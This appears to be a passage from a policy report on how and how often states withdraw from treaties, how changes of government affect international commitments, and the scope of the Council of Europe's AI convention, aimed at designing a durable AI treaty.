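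The Supreme Court came closest to deciding whether a president can end a treaty alone in *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, using its one-year notice clause, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling. In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case, without a majority opinion. Four justices considered it a political question. Lewis Powell thought it premature because Congress had not formally opposed the president. William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision on the narrow ground that the president decides which foreign governments to recognise.

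The ruling set no precedent on who holds the power to withdraw from treaties, which in practice left it with the president. When George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002.

Congress has since tried to set conditions by statute. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later advised that the requirement was unconstitutional. Congress went further for NATO in December 2023, barring the president from leaving the alliance, or spending federal money on leaving, without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress.

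No president has tested the NATO law. The law would remove Powell's objection, because Congress has now taken a position. A court would still have to find that someone has the right to sue, and the executive branch would probably repeat its argument from 2020. Congress could put the same restriction in the implementing law for an AI treaty, and the Senate could make it a condition of consent. Either would make withdrawal slower and more embarrassing, though perhaps not illegal.

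### Three cancelled American signatures

Bill Clinton signed the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under-secretary of state, sent the UN secretary-general a three-sentence letter saying that the United States did not intend to join and "has no legal obligations arising from its signature". Congress then barred most cooperation with the court, and the State Department persuaded many governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it. But American policy kept changing with the government's interests, and in 2005 the same administration let the UN Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court.

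The United States withdrew its signature from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, in January 2017, less than a year after signing. The agreement could not take effect without the United States, because it required ratification by countries with 85% of the group's combined output. The other eleven signed a new version in 2018 that suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had wanted. The withdrawal changed no American tariffs, since the original agreement had never applied, but it put American exporters at a disadvantage. Japan cut its duty on beef from the new agreement's members to 27.5% at the end of 2018, while American beef still faced a 38.5% duty until a separate deal closed the gap in 2020.

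The Arms Trade Treaty sets standards for exporting conventional weapons. Barack Obama's administration signed it in 2013, and Donald Trump cancelled the signature by letter in July 2019. A 1976 statute required American arms manufacturers to get export licences before, during and after the nearly six years the signature lasted, so the cancellation did not change what the law required of them.

Governments rarely send a letter to cancel a treaty signature. US presidents have left some treaties pending in the Senate since 1949 rather than cancel the signatures, because leaving a signature in place has almost no consequences for them. So a signature that nobody has cancelled is weak evidence that the government still means to ratify. Public lists of signatories can also mislead. The UN's list for the Rome Statute still includes the United States, with the 2002 letter cancelling its signature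 in a note.

### Three arms control treaties

The United States has also left three arms control treaties that it had ratified. Two of them were the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

| Treaty | Signed | Notice | Exit | What the United States did next |
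|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Began building a missile defence site in Alaska two days later |
| INF | 1987 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a banned range 16 days later |
| Open Skies | 1992 | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Retired its observation aircraft in 2021 |

Each withdrawal took effect exactly six months after notice, as the treaty required. The notice period delayed prohibited acts but not preparations for them. The INF Treaty banned testing and production but not research, and the Pentagon had started research on a new missile in 2017, more than a year before the United States gave notice.

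The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia responded by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. But they were meant to protect the whole country, which the treaty had prohibited.

Before the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, it accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, and NATO agreed, so the withdrawal removed a limit that Russia had probably been breaking. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did. The United States sent a launcher to the Philippines in 2024, and Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. The American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty mostly meant losing information, and Russia left that treaty too, in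 December 2021.

### The Paris Agreement and the exits of 2025 and 2026

Leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change takes longer, because a party must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it and then give a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave and gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later. Joe Biden's administration brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The withdrawal took almost three and a half years from the announcement, and the United States was out of the agreement for 107 days.

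The US exit from the Paris Agreement made no direct difference to American companies, because the agreement requires each country to set a climate target but not to meet it. The rule that mattered to power companies was the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on their carbon emissions, which the Supreme Court had suspended in 2016. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed repealing it in October 2017, two years before the government could give notice that it was leaving the agreement.

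The second US exit from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three-year bar on withdrawal had run out. Trump's government gave notice on 27 January 2025, effective a year later, as the UN, the treaty's depositary, recorded in *United States of America* (2025). The following month Trump ordered a review of American membership of treaties and international organisations, which led to a larger round of exits, according to Scientific American. On 7 January 2026 he directed the government to leave 66 bodies and treaties, WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) reports. WRI, an environmental research group, called the plan to leave the UN climate convention, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, a "strategic blunder".

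About half of the 66 organisations on the United States' withdrawal list are UN bodies. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the list is less drastic than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, are on the list. Many of the other entries are forums, funds and programmes. The United States could not leave the UN University, which is on the list, because states are not members of it. It kept its places in the UN itself and the World Bank, where it has the most power.

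The most important exits of 2025 and 2026 were at different stages in early December 2026:

| Body or treaty | American status |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Out since January 2026 |
| Paris Agreement | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Leaves on 31 December 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |

The date when the United States leaves the climate convention comes from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then, the country is still a party, and Trump could cancel its withdrawal notice.

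The withdrawal from the climate convention is also the most serious of these exits, because the Senate consented to the convention in 1992 and only its parties can belong to the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin under the 1992 vote or would need a new one. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, considers the withdrawal unlawful (*Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty*, 2026). After *Goldwater*, a court would probably decline to rule unless Congress objected.

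### Exits outside the United States

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five nearby countries to leave the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which had 166 parties before they withdrew. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025. The three Baltic states had left by 27 December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity. These were the first withdrawals in the convention's history (Ichikawa, 2025, *Statement by the 22MSP President*).

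A state at war that withdraws from the Mine Ban Treaty must keep obeying it until the fighting ends. So Ukraine, a party, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other parties ruled in December that the text does not allow suspension. The ruling carried no penalty, and Ukraine has already used mines, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide from the Quaker lobby group FCNL.

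Finland shows how completely leaving a treaty can reverse what it achieved. It joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. When Finland gave notice of withdrawal in July 2025, its Ministry for Foreign Affairs explained that leaving would let the country bring mines back into its defences. By October 2026 the government was planning to acquire a million of them. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises the plan for the danger to civilians. Lithuania and Poland also intend to start producing mines. Arms manufacturers in these countries could not legally make the mines before, so the exits lifted a real constraint on companies.

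The withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty have had little time to cause casualties. Landmines and similar explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But no withdrawal took effect until four days before the end of that year. Most of the recent mine use that FCNL lists was by armed groups and by governments that never joined the treaty, such as Russia and Myanmar.

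On 2 June 2025, Hungary gave notice that it would leave the ICC a year later. The prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had signed the Rome Statute himself in 1999. Orbán lost office before the year was up, and the new parliament voted by 133 to 37 to stay, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*. The government cancelled the notice on 29 May 2026, four days before it would have taken effect, as the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records. Although it remained a member throughout, Hungary broke the court's rules by failing to arrest the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, when he visited two months before the notice.

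Venezuela may still leave the International Criminal Court (ICC). Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026) reported that the Venezuelan government announced its withdrawal in July 2026, saying the court was geographically biased. The same one-year wait applies.

North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most useful case for AI negotiators to study. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended the notice one day before it expired. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and said that only one day of notice remained. It had built up its nuclear programme while in the treaty, partly in secret, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

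### How often states leave

Helfer compared 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 with 32,021 ratifications, a ratio of roughly one to 21. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits equalled between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications made up to then, or 0.1% to 0.3% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a state would have a 1% to 3% chance of leaving a treaty within ten years of ratifying it.

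Withdrawals are also concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost even one member. Older treaties were more likely to lose a member, and many withdrawals were routine, with a state leaving an outdated treaty as it joined the revised one. This may help explain why the countries most prone to withdrawing include some that readily join treaties, such as Canada and Sweden, according to *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*. The paper found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones.

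Withdrawals from international organisations are rarer still. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organisations, or three to four a year. If 190 countries each belonged to 50 organisations, roughly one membership in 2,700 would end each year. The rate has not risen recently. Countries did not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and about half of the countries that did leave later returned.

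Governments often threaten to withdraw from a treaty in order to bargain. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs and cancelled the notice before it took effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when their relative power was declining. Strong enforcement did not make exit more likely. This matters for AI because enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance effective. One country's exit rarely leads others to leave, although eight states followed Britain out of the UN's industrial development agency between 2012 and 2017.

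These averages are too low for the United States and arms control. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 on which the country withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation, about two a year, though not all were formal withdrawals. The record on nuclear arms treaties is more informative. Seven between Washington and Moscow have entered into force, from the ABM Treaty to New START, which expired in February 2026. The United States withdrew from two of them, each after about thirty years. The seven treaties were in force for about 170 years in total, so the rate of American withdrawal was a little over 1% a year, or about 11% over ten years. Two withdrawals are too few to give a precise rate, but this rate is several times Helfer's average and a better starting point for a treaty that limits AI training.

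### What companies must still do after an exit

Leaving a treaty does not repeal the domestic law that implements it. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, after its environment minister put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion. Parliament had to pass a law in June 2012 to repeal the statute that committed the government to the protocol. If the United States left the Chemical Weapons Convention, American chemical plants would still have to file reports under the 1998 implementing act until Congress changed it.

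A president who withdrew the country from an AI treaty would therefore still need Congress to lift the legal limits on companies. The president alone could loosen those limits by rewriting regulations or telling the agency not to enforce them. Congress could also write the law to expire automatically on withdrawal, and companies would have a strong interest in asking for that. If Congress had never passed an implementing law, withdrawal would change nothing for private developers, as with the Arms Trade Treaty.

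Six months' notice would also protect the remaining parties less under an AI treaty than it did in arms control. A company could use the time to buy chips and prepare data, then start a prohibited training run on the day the exit took effect, much as the Pentagon had a missile ready to test in 2019. Other governments could spend the six months trying to persuade the country to stay, but that probably wouldn't be long enough to build defences against the resulting model. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement after 107 days with little harm done, because emissions over so short a period hardly affect the climate. If a developer published a dangerous model during a gap of that length, rejoining would not undo the damage, because the model would stay public.

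## What a change of government does to international commitments

A government that signs an AI treaty will often have left office before the treaty applies to any company. Over the past century, new leaders of democracies mostly kept their predecessors' international promises. They were less consistent on trade, which resembles AI regulation more than military alliances do. Partisan division has probably weakened this pattern in the United States.

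### New leaders and their predecessors' promises

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined whether changes of leadership affected bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. Nondemocracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader depended on different domestic groups from the previous one, as when a party backed by trade unions replaces one backed by business. In democracies, such a change had no effect. The study was a test of the nineteenth-century French writer Alexis de Tocqueville's worry that frequent elections could make a democracy's promises unreliable (noted in Rice University's *New Rice book*).

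In 2015 Michaela Mattes, Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll reported a similar contrast in UN General Assembly votes. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) covers four areas of policy, using data from 1919 to 2018 on every country with more than 500,000 people.

| Policy area | Nondemocracies, after a change in the leader's supporters | Democracies, after the same change |
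|---|---|---|
| Military alliances | More change | More consistent |
| UN General Assembly votes | More change | More consistent |
| Economic sanctions | More change | More consistent |
| Trade | More change | More change |

The United States is such a steady user of sanctions that the effect on sanctions appears only when the researchers leave it out.

*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) gives two reasons why a change of leader alters foreign policy less in democracies than in autocracies. A democratic leader needs the support of about half the voters, so two successive leaders usually share many supporters, while an autocrat may need only a small group whose support the next autocrat does not need. Legislatures, courts and officials can also stop or slow a democratic leader's new policy. A South African court ruled that the government could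 not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Congress prevented Donald Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term.

Trade is the exception, which is worrying for AI because a cap on training compute, like a tariff, would create obvious winners and losers at home, whereas an alliance seldom threatens a particular company's business. However, Joe Biden kept most of Trump's trade policy towards China, which Mattes attributes partly to the two presidents competing for the same blue-collar voters. An AI treaty would be more likely to survive a change of president if it had supporters in both parties' coalitions, because any new president would lose votes by leaving it.

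New leaders can also make cooperation easier. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* found that rivalries between states were much more likely to end after a change in the groups that kept a leader in power. *Country or leader?* found that countries with new leaders voted with the United States more often on the UN votes that Washington considered important, but their other votes changed little. So a government that refuses to sign an AI treaty may be followed by one that is open to signing.

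### Whether other countries blame the leader or the state

In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, Bill Clinton said that the United States had no quarrel with the country's people, only with its leaders. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) builds a theory on this distinction. It uses the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating in any one round, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

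In the usual version of the game, a player who has been cheated may refuse to cooperate ever again. In McGillivray and Smith's version, players refuse to cooperate only with the leader who cheated and are willing to cooperate with the next one. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who breaks a promise.

Suppose a leader gets 3 points for each year of mutual cooperation, 1 point for each year when both sides cheat, and 5 points for cheating a partner who cooperates. The leader values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. Cooperating indefinitely is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 points now and 1 a year afterwards, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperating is at least as good if *d* is at least 0.5. If citizens remove a leader who cheats, and that leader gets nothing more, cheating is worth only 5 points. Cooperating is then at least as good if *d* is at least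 0.4, so other countries can trust a wider range of leaders.

Leaders value the future less if they expect to lose office soon, so a president near the end of a final term has the least to lose by cheating. In an autocracy, citizens usually cannot remove the leader, and the theory predicts that once cooperation breaks down, it will not resume while that leader remains in power.

Other governments let Biden's administration back into the Paris Agreement within weeks, as the theory would predict. But accepting the US back did not prevent it from withdrawing again. If a country elects opponents of a treaty about half the time, its partners can trust each new president and still doubt that the country will keep its commitments.

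### How partisan division weakens American promises

*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) describes three advantages that scholars attribute to democracies in foreign affairs: stable policies, threats and promises that adversaries find credible, and a record of keeping commitments to allies. All three depend on voters and rival politicians holding leaders to account.

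Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to a president's handling of an imagined foreign crisis. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. Respondents tended to approve of their own party's president and disapprove of the other party's president for doing the same thing. Voters who judge this way will not punish their own president for breaking an international promise. They may also accept a new promise from that president, so a president who signed an AI treaty could persuade many doubters in the party to support it.

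When Barack Obama negotiated the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, White House officials at first expected moderate Republicans to support it. But Senator Tom Cotton organised an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Domestic opposition ordinarily helps a negotiator, who can demand better terms because the legislature will reject bad ones. Cotton instead gave Iran reason to doubt that even good terms would last. The deal took effect without bipartisan support, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Myrick argues that polarisation also pushes presidents towards agreements like this one, which need no votes from the other party and are easy to leave.

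Myrick does not think all foreign policy has become partisan. The parties in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel are further apart on foreign affairs than those in the United States. Congress still cooperates across party lines on sanctions, defence spending and technological competition with other great powers. Agreement on technological competition could work against an AI treaty, because members of both parties who want to beat China may vote for chip factories and export controls but refuse limits on American laboratories.

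Leeds and Mattes's data end in 2018, and events since then suggest that the historical average is now too optimistic for the United States. Trump's first term still fitted their theory fairly well, since the United States stayed in NATO and Congress kept the Russia sanctions. But Mattes warned in 2023 that a polarised electorate might leave no centrist voters to keep policy moderate, and that leaders might start undoing their predecessors' work for its own sake. The many American exits in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with that warning, though one president's decisions cannot show how much of the change will last.

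### How allies and rivals discount American promises

Cooperation usually requires sacrifices at the start, as Mattes points out, so a foreign government needs to believe that the benefits will last long enough to justify them. Suppose the opposition wins half of American presidential elections and withdraws from an AI treaty after half of its wins. The treaty would have a 75% chance of surviving each election and a 42% chance of surviving three. If a statute reduced the chance of withdrawal after an opposition win to 10%, the treaty's chance of surviving three elections would rise to 86%.

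Most of the direct evidence comes from surveys of the public, not of the people who negotiate treaties. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,008 British adults in October 2018. One group first read that American politicians and voters increasingly disagreed about policy, another read that Americans increasingly disliked the other party, and a control group read neither.

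Reading about disagreement over policy made respondents about 7 percentage points more likely to doubt that the United States would be a reliable partner in future, but it did not reduce their belief that the United States would defend Britain. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect. The effects were small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the control group was already sceptical of American promises. Still, the result suggests that division does more damage to new agreements, such as an AI treaty, than to old ones.

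Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, surveyed 6,009 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain in August 2024. Respondents read about an imaginary American government in 2028, with its features varied at random, and said how favourably they would view it.

| Feature of the imaginary government | Change in share viewing it favourably |
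|---|---|
| Highly polarised public, compared with a less polarised one | 17.6 points lower |
| Very partisan president, compared with a moderate one | 14.6 points lower |
| Congress and presidency held by different parties | 8.7 points lower |
| Democratic majority in Congress, compared with a Republican one | 4.1 points higher |

Which party the president belonged to made little difference. Polarisation and a partisan president also reduced confidence that the United States could deter attacks. A smaller survey of Americans and Britons in June 2025 gave broadly similar results. The effects look larger than Myrick's partly because the survey described a very partisan president's beliefs as "extreme", which invites disapproval. The main figures also include American respondents, and liking a government is not the same as trusting its promises.

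These results are hard to reconcile with McGillivray and Smith's theory, because a new leader would not remove the main cause of distrust. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, a 2026 notice of the published study, says that doubts about American reliability may persist even after the other party takes power.

Americans may support a commitment less once it becomes partisan. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (Bäcker-Peral and Park, 2023) used four survey experiments to test how far party cues change voters' willingness to defend South Korea. Webley-Brown and Sukin cite it as evidence that polarisation could make it harder for the United States to fulfil its alliance commitments.

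Rivals do not seem to become more aggressive when the United States is divided. Rival governments showed no robust rise in hostility after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, and telling Chinese respondents about American polarisation did not clearly increase their support for a more assertive foreign policy. But rivals may still refuse to sign a treaty that they expect the next president to abandon.

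*International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* found that states in bilateral alliances with unreliable partners signed more bilateral alliances. If American promises on AI looked unreliable, allies would probably protect themselves by signing agreements with one another and investing in their own chips and models, which would make it harder to limit the American industry by treaty later.

### The form of the agreement as a signal

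Martin (2003) argues in *The President and International Commitments* that a formal treaty signals a president's intention to comply, because winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and political effort. On this view, presidents should use treaties for the agreements that matter most, a prediction Martin tested on American agreements from 1980 to 1999.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways to make a promise believable, which the political scientist James Fearon called "tying hands" and "sinking costs". Leaders tie their hands when breaking the promise later would hurt them, and they sink costs when making the promise is itself a burden, whatever happens next. A long campaign for Senate approval sinks costs, and a government ties its hands by joining a treaty whose partners can punish it for breaking the terms. A president who signs an AI treaty but never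 sends it to the Senate does very little of either.

Formal treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied all 7,966 American agreements in an official list covering 1982 to 2012 and found a significant difference, even after controlling for other influences on how long agreements stayed in force. Nyarko attributes it to the political difficulty of going through the Senate. Presidents may also send the Senate the agreements that already have support in both parties, and those would last longer under any procedure.

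*Samsons or Methuselahs*, a reply to Nyarko, contrasts Martin's view with that of Oona Hathaway, an American law professor. Hathaway argued that a president can leave a treaty more easily than an agreement approved by Congress, and that Congress may never pass the law needed to carry out a treaty. *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008) explains that if a president withdraws from a treaty, any direct effect it had in American law ends, but a statute that approved an agreement stays in force.

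The disagreement matters less for AI because limits on companies would almost certainly depend on a statute under either procedure. Whether Congress has passed that statute is therefore a better guide than the Senate vote to whether American limits on AI developers will last.

### Authoritarian governments

Authoritarian leaders can reverse their own promises without leaving office. Vladimir Putin signed Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2000 and revoked it in 2023. China and Britain agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its own system for 50 years after 1997. In 2017 China was still governed by the Communist Party, but its foreign ministry called that binding treaty a historical document with no practical significance.

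Leeds and Mattes compare policies before and after a change in a leader's supporters, so their method reveals little about reversals that happen without such a change. It may make some long-lasting authoritarian governments look steadier than they are. When such a government changes hands, the findings on alliances suggest that its promises are at greater risk than a democracy's would be.

Chinese leaders can also constrain companies without a treaty. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. If China's leaders signed an AI treaty and wanted to enforce it, they could probably restrict developers much faster than an American president. They could lift the restrictions just as quickly, and Chinese courts and newspapers would not stop them.

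A long gap between signature and ratification means something different in China than in the United States, where a president may favour a treaty but lack the votes to ratify it. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, though its legislature would hardly have resisted if the party's leaders had wanted ratification. If China left an AI treaty unratified for five years, the most likely explanation would be that its leaders did not want to be bound by it.

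### What makes a commitment last

A statute is the strongest protection for an international commitment in the United States, because a new president needs Congress to repeal it. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to cut HFCs (refrigerant gases that warm the climate), is an example. Trump did not send it to the Senate in his first term, but in December 2020 he signed a spending bill in which Congress had included a similar schedule of cuts. The Senate approved the amendment only in 2022, by 69 votes to 27, so companies had a legal duty to cut HFCs almost two years before the United States ratified it. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed relaxing some of its rules on HFCs in new equipment, but the cuts themselves remained in the statute.

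Enforcement also needs money every year. Congress normally decides how much, but a hostile president can sometimes avoid spending it. In August 2025 Trump moved to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold most of it while a lawsuit continued. An AI regulator that charged developers for licences would be somewhat safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees, although Congress must still approve its spending.

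An agency with experienced staff can carry on a policy while political leaders are busy with something else. Malis and Thrall (2025) examined more than 5,000 agreements that the United States made with individual countries between 1989 and 2016, and found that embassies with more capable staff pursued more cooperation during presidential re-election campaigns. Mattes makes a similar point about the Philippines, where officials used to working with the United States helped slow Rodrigo Duterte's turn towards China. Staff offer much less protection against a president who sets out to abolish their agency. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had thousands of employees and a basis in statute, but Trump's administration shut down its independent operations within six months of taking office.

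Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may defend it. American power companies spent about $18 billion on equipment to meet a 2012 limit on mercury pollution, then asked Trump's first administration to leave the limit in place. With the equipment already installed, repeal would mainly have helped competitors that had not bought any. In 2020 the administration withdrew the legal finding behind the limit but kept the limit itself.

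Whether an AI commitment survives a change of government depends on what the treaty requires. A developer that has built secure facilities and hired a testing team has already paid much of the cost of complying, and may want its rivals to face the same requirement. A cap on training compute gives the company no such investment to protect. As chips improve, the cap keeps the company from training models it otherwise could, so it has more reason to seek repeal each year.

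Commitments also last when a country would lose benefits by leaving. *Terminating Alliances*, which studied bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, found that governments were less likely to break an alliance opportunistically if it was linked to cooperation on other issues, and more likely to break one after their relative power changed. Relative power in AI can shift within months, so a treaty that seemed fair to both the United States and China when they signed it might seem a bad deal to one of them before the next election. Linking the limits to chip supplies or market access would give the country that pulled ahead a reason to stay, as long as it valued those benefits more than its lead.

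## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its reach over developers

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, adopted in May 2024, is the first AI treaty with legally binding obligations. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified it and it was not in force. Signing does not seem to have created a legal duty for any company. The rules developers must follow come from other laws, and most signatories have not said how they would apply the convention to private companies.

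### What the convention requires of governments

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the text between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and 11 other countries, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. It appears in full in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (Despite the similar name, the Council of the European Union is a separate body, made up of ministers from EU governments.) The aim, in Article 1, is to make activities in the whole life of an AI system "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". To that end a party must have measures that:

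- identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems, with testing before first use "where appropriate"
- provide transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- protect privacy and equality, and make someone accountable for harm
- give people enough information to contest a decision that relied on AI, and somewhere to complain

Each party must also name an independent body to check compliance, report on its progress within two years of joining, and consider whether to ban particular uses of AI.

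Most of these duties use the phrase "adopt or maintain", so a government can meet them with laws it already has. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention confirms that existing and new measures may be equally sufficient. It also lists guidance, administrative practice and industry self-regulation as possible measures. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, but governments that want to do little will probably cite it. According to the report, the convention creates no new human rights and applies each party's existing obligations to AI.

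The convention has no court and no penalties. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and a Conference of the Parties can make recommendations. Judging by the 2022 meta-analysis, a treaty without enforcement is weakly designed. A party can also leave easily, by giving notice at any time. Its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so notice given on 10 January would end its obligations on 1 May, about two months sooner than under the nuclear arms treaties.

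### Exemptions for security, defence and research

Three exemptions take much of what worries people about advanced AI outside the convention's scope. Article 3(4) excludes national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute does the same. Under Article 3(2), parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The national security exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so it covers a private company that builds a system for an intelligence agency. If the company sells the same system to hospitals, the convention covers that use.

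The research exemption matters most for developers. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size without the convention applying to the training run. Once the company releases the model, the model's design and development should in principle comply, according to the explanatory report. The exemption is reasonable for a biased hiring tool, which harms nobody until an employer uses it, but poorly suited to a model that is dangerous to train or easy to steal before release. A government could argue that such a model threatens the right to life and that the convention therefore covers it, but nothing obliges the government to take that view.

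Civil society groups objected to the security exemption in September 2023, urging governments to keep the words "national security" out of the treaty or to mention it only as a ground for limiting rights by law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the result as a blanket exemption. It also argues that the unclear scope could undermine legal certainty, especially in the private sector, because companies do so much of the development.

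### The choice over private companies

Article 3(1) treats companies differently depending on whom they work for. Under paragraph (a), a party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". A firm that runs a welfare agency's fraud detection system therefore has the same duties as the agency.

For all other companies, paragraph (b) requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. The party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's main duties to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, the second option does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. A government could therefore fulfil this binding duty through voluntary company pledges.

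Negotiators fought for months over whether the convention should cover private companies. American officials wanted a text that would cover companies only if a government opted in, and in January 2024 the EU prepared to push back against leaving the private sector out. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has always held that the treaty should cover private actors. It also considered self-regulation by companies inadequate, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page on the negotiations kept by CAIDP, a Washington campaign group. The adopted text is a compromise that kept the United States in the negotiations. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* similarly attributes the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated it.

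Only three signatories have made a declaration on companies, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The Dutch government is not the depositary, but the database's dates for the EU and Albania match the Council of Europe's notices.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declaration on private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
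| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Will apply the convention's duties through its AI Act |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Will apply the convention's duties |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Will take "other appropriate measures" |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | None |
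| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | No | None |

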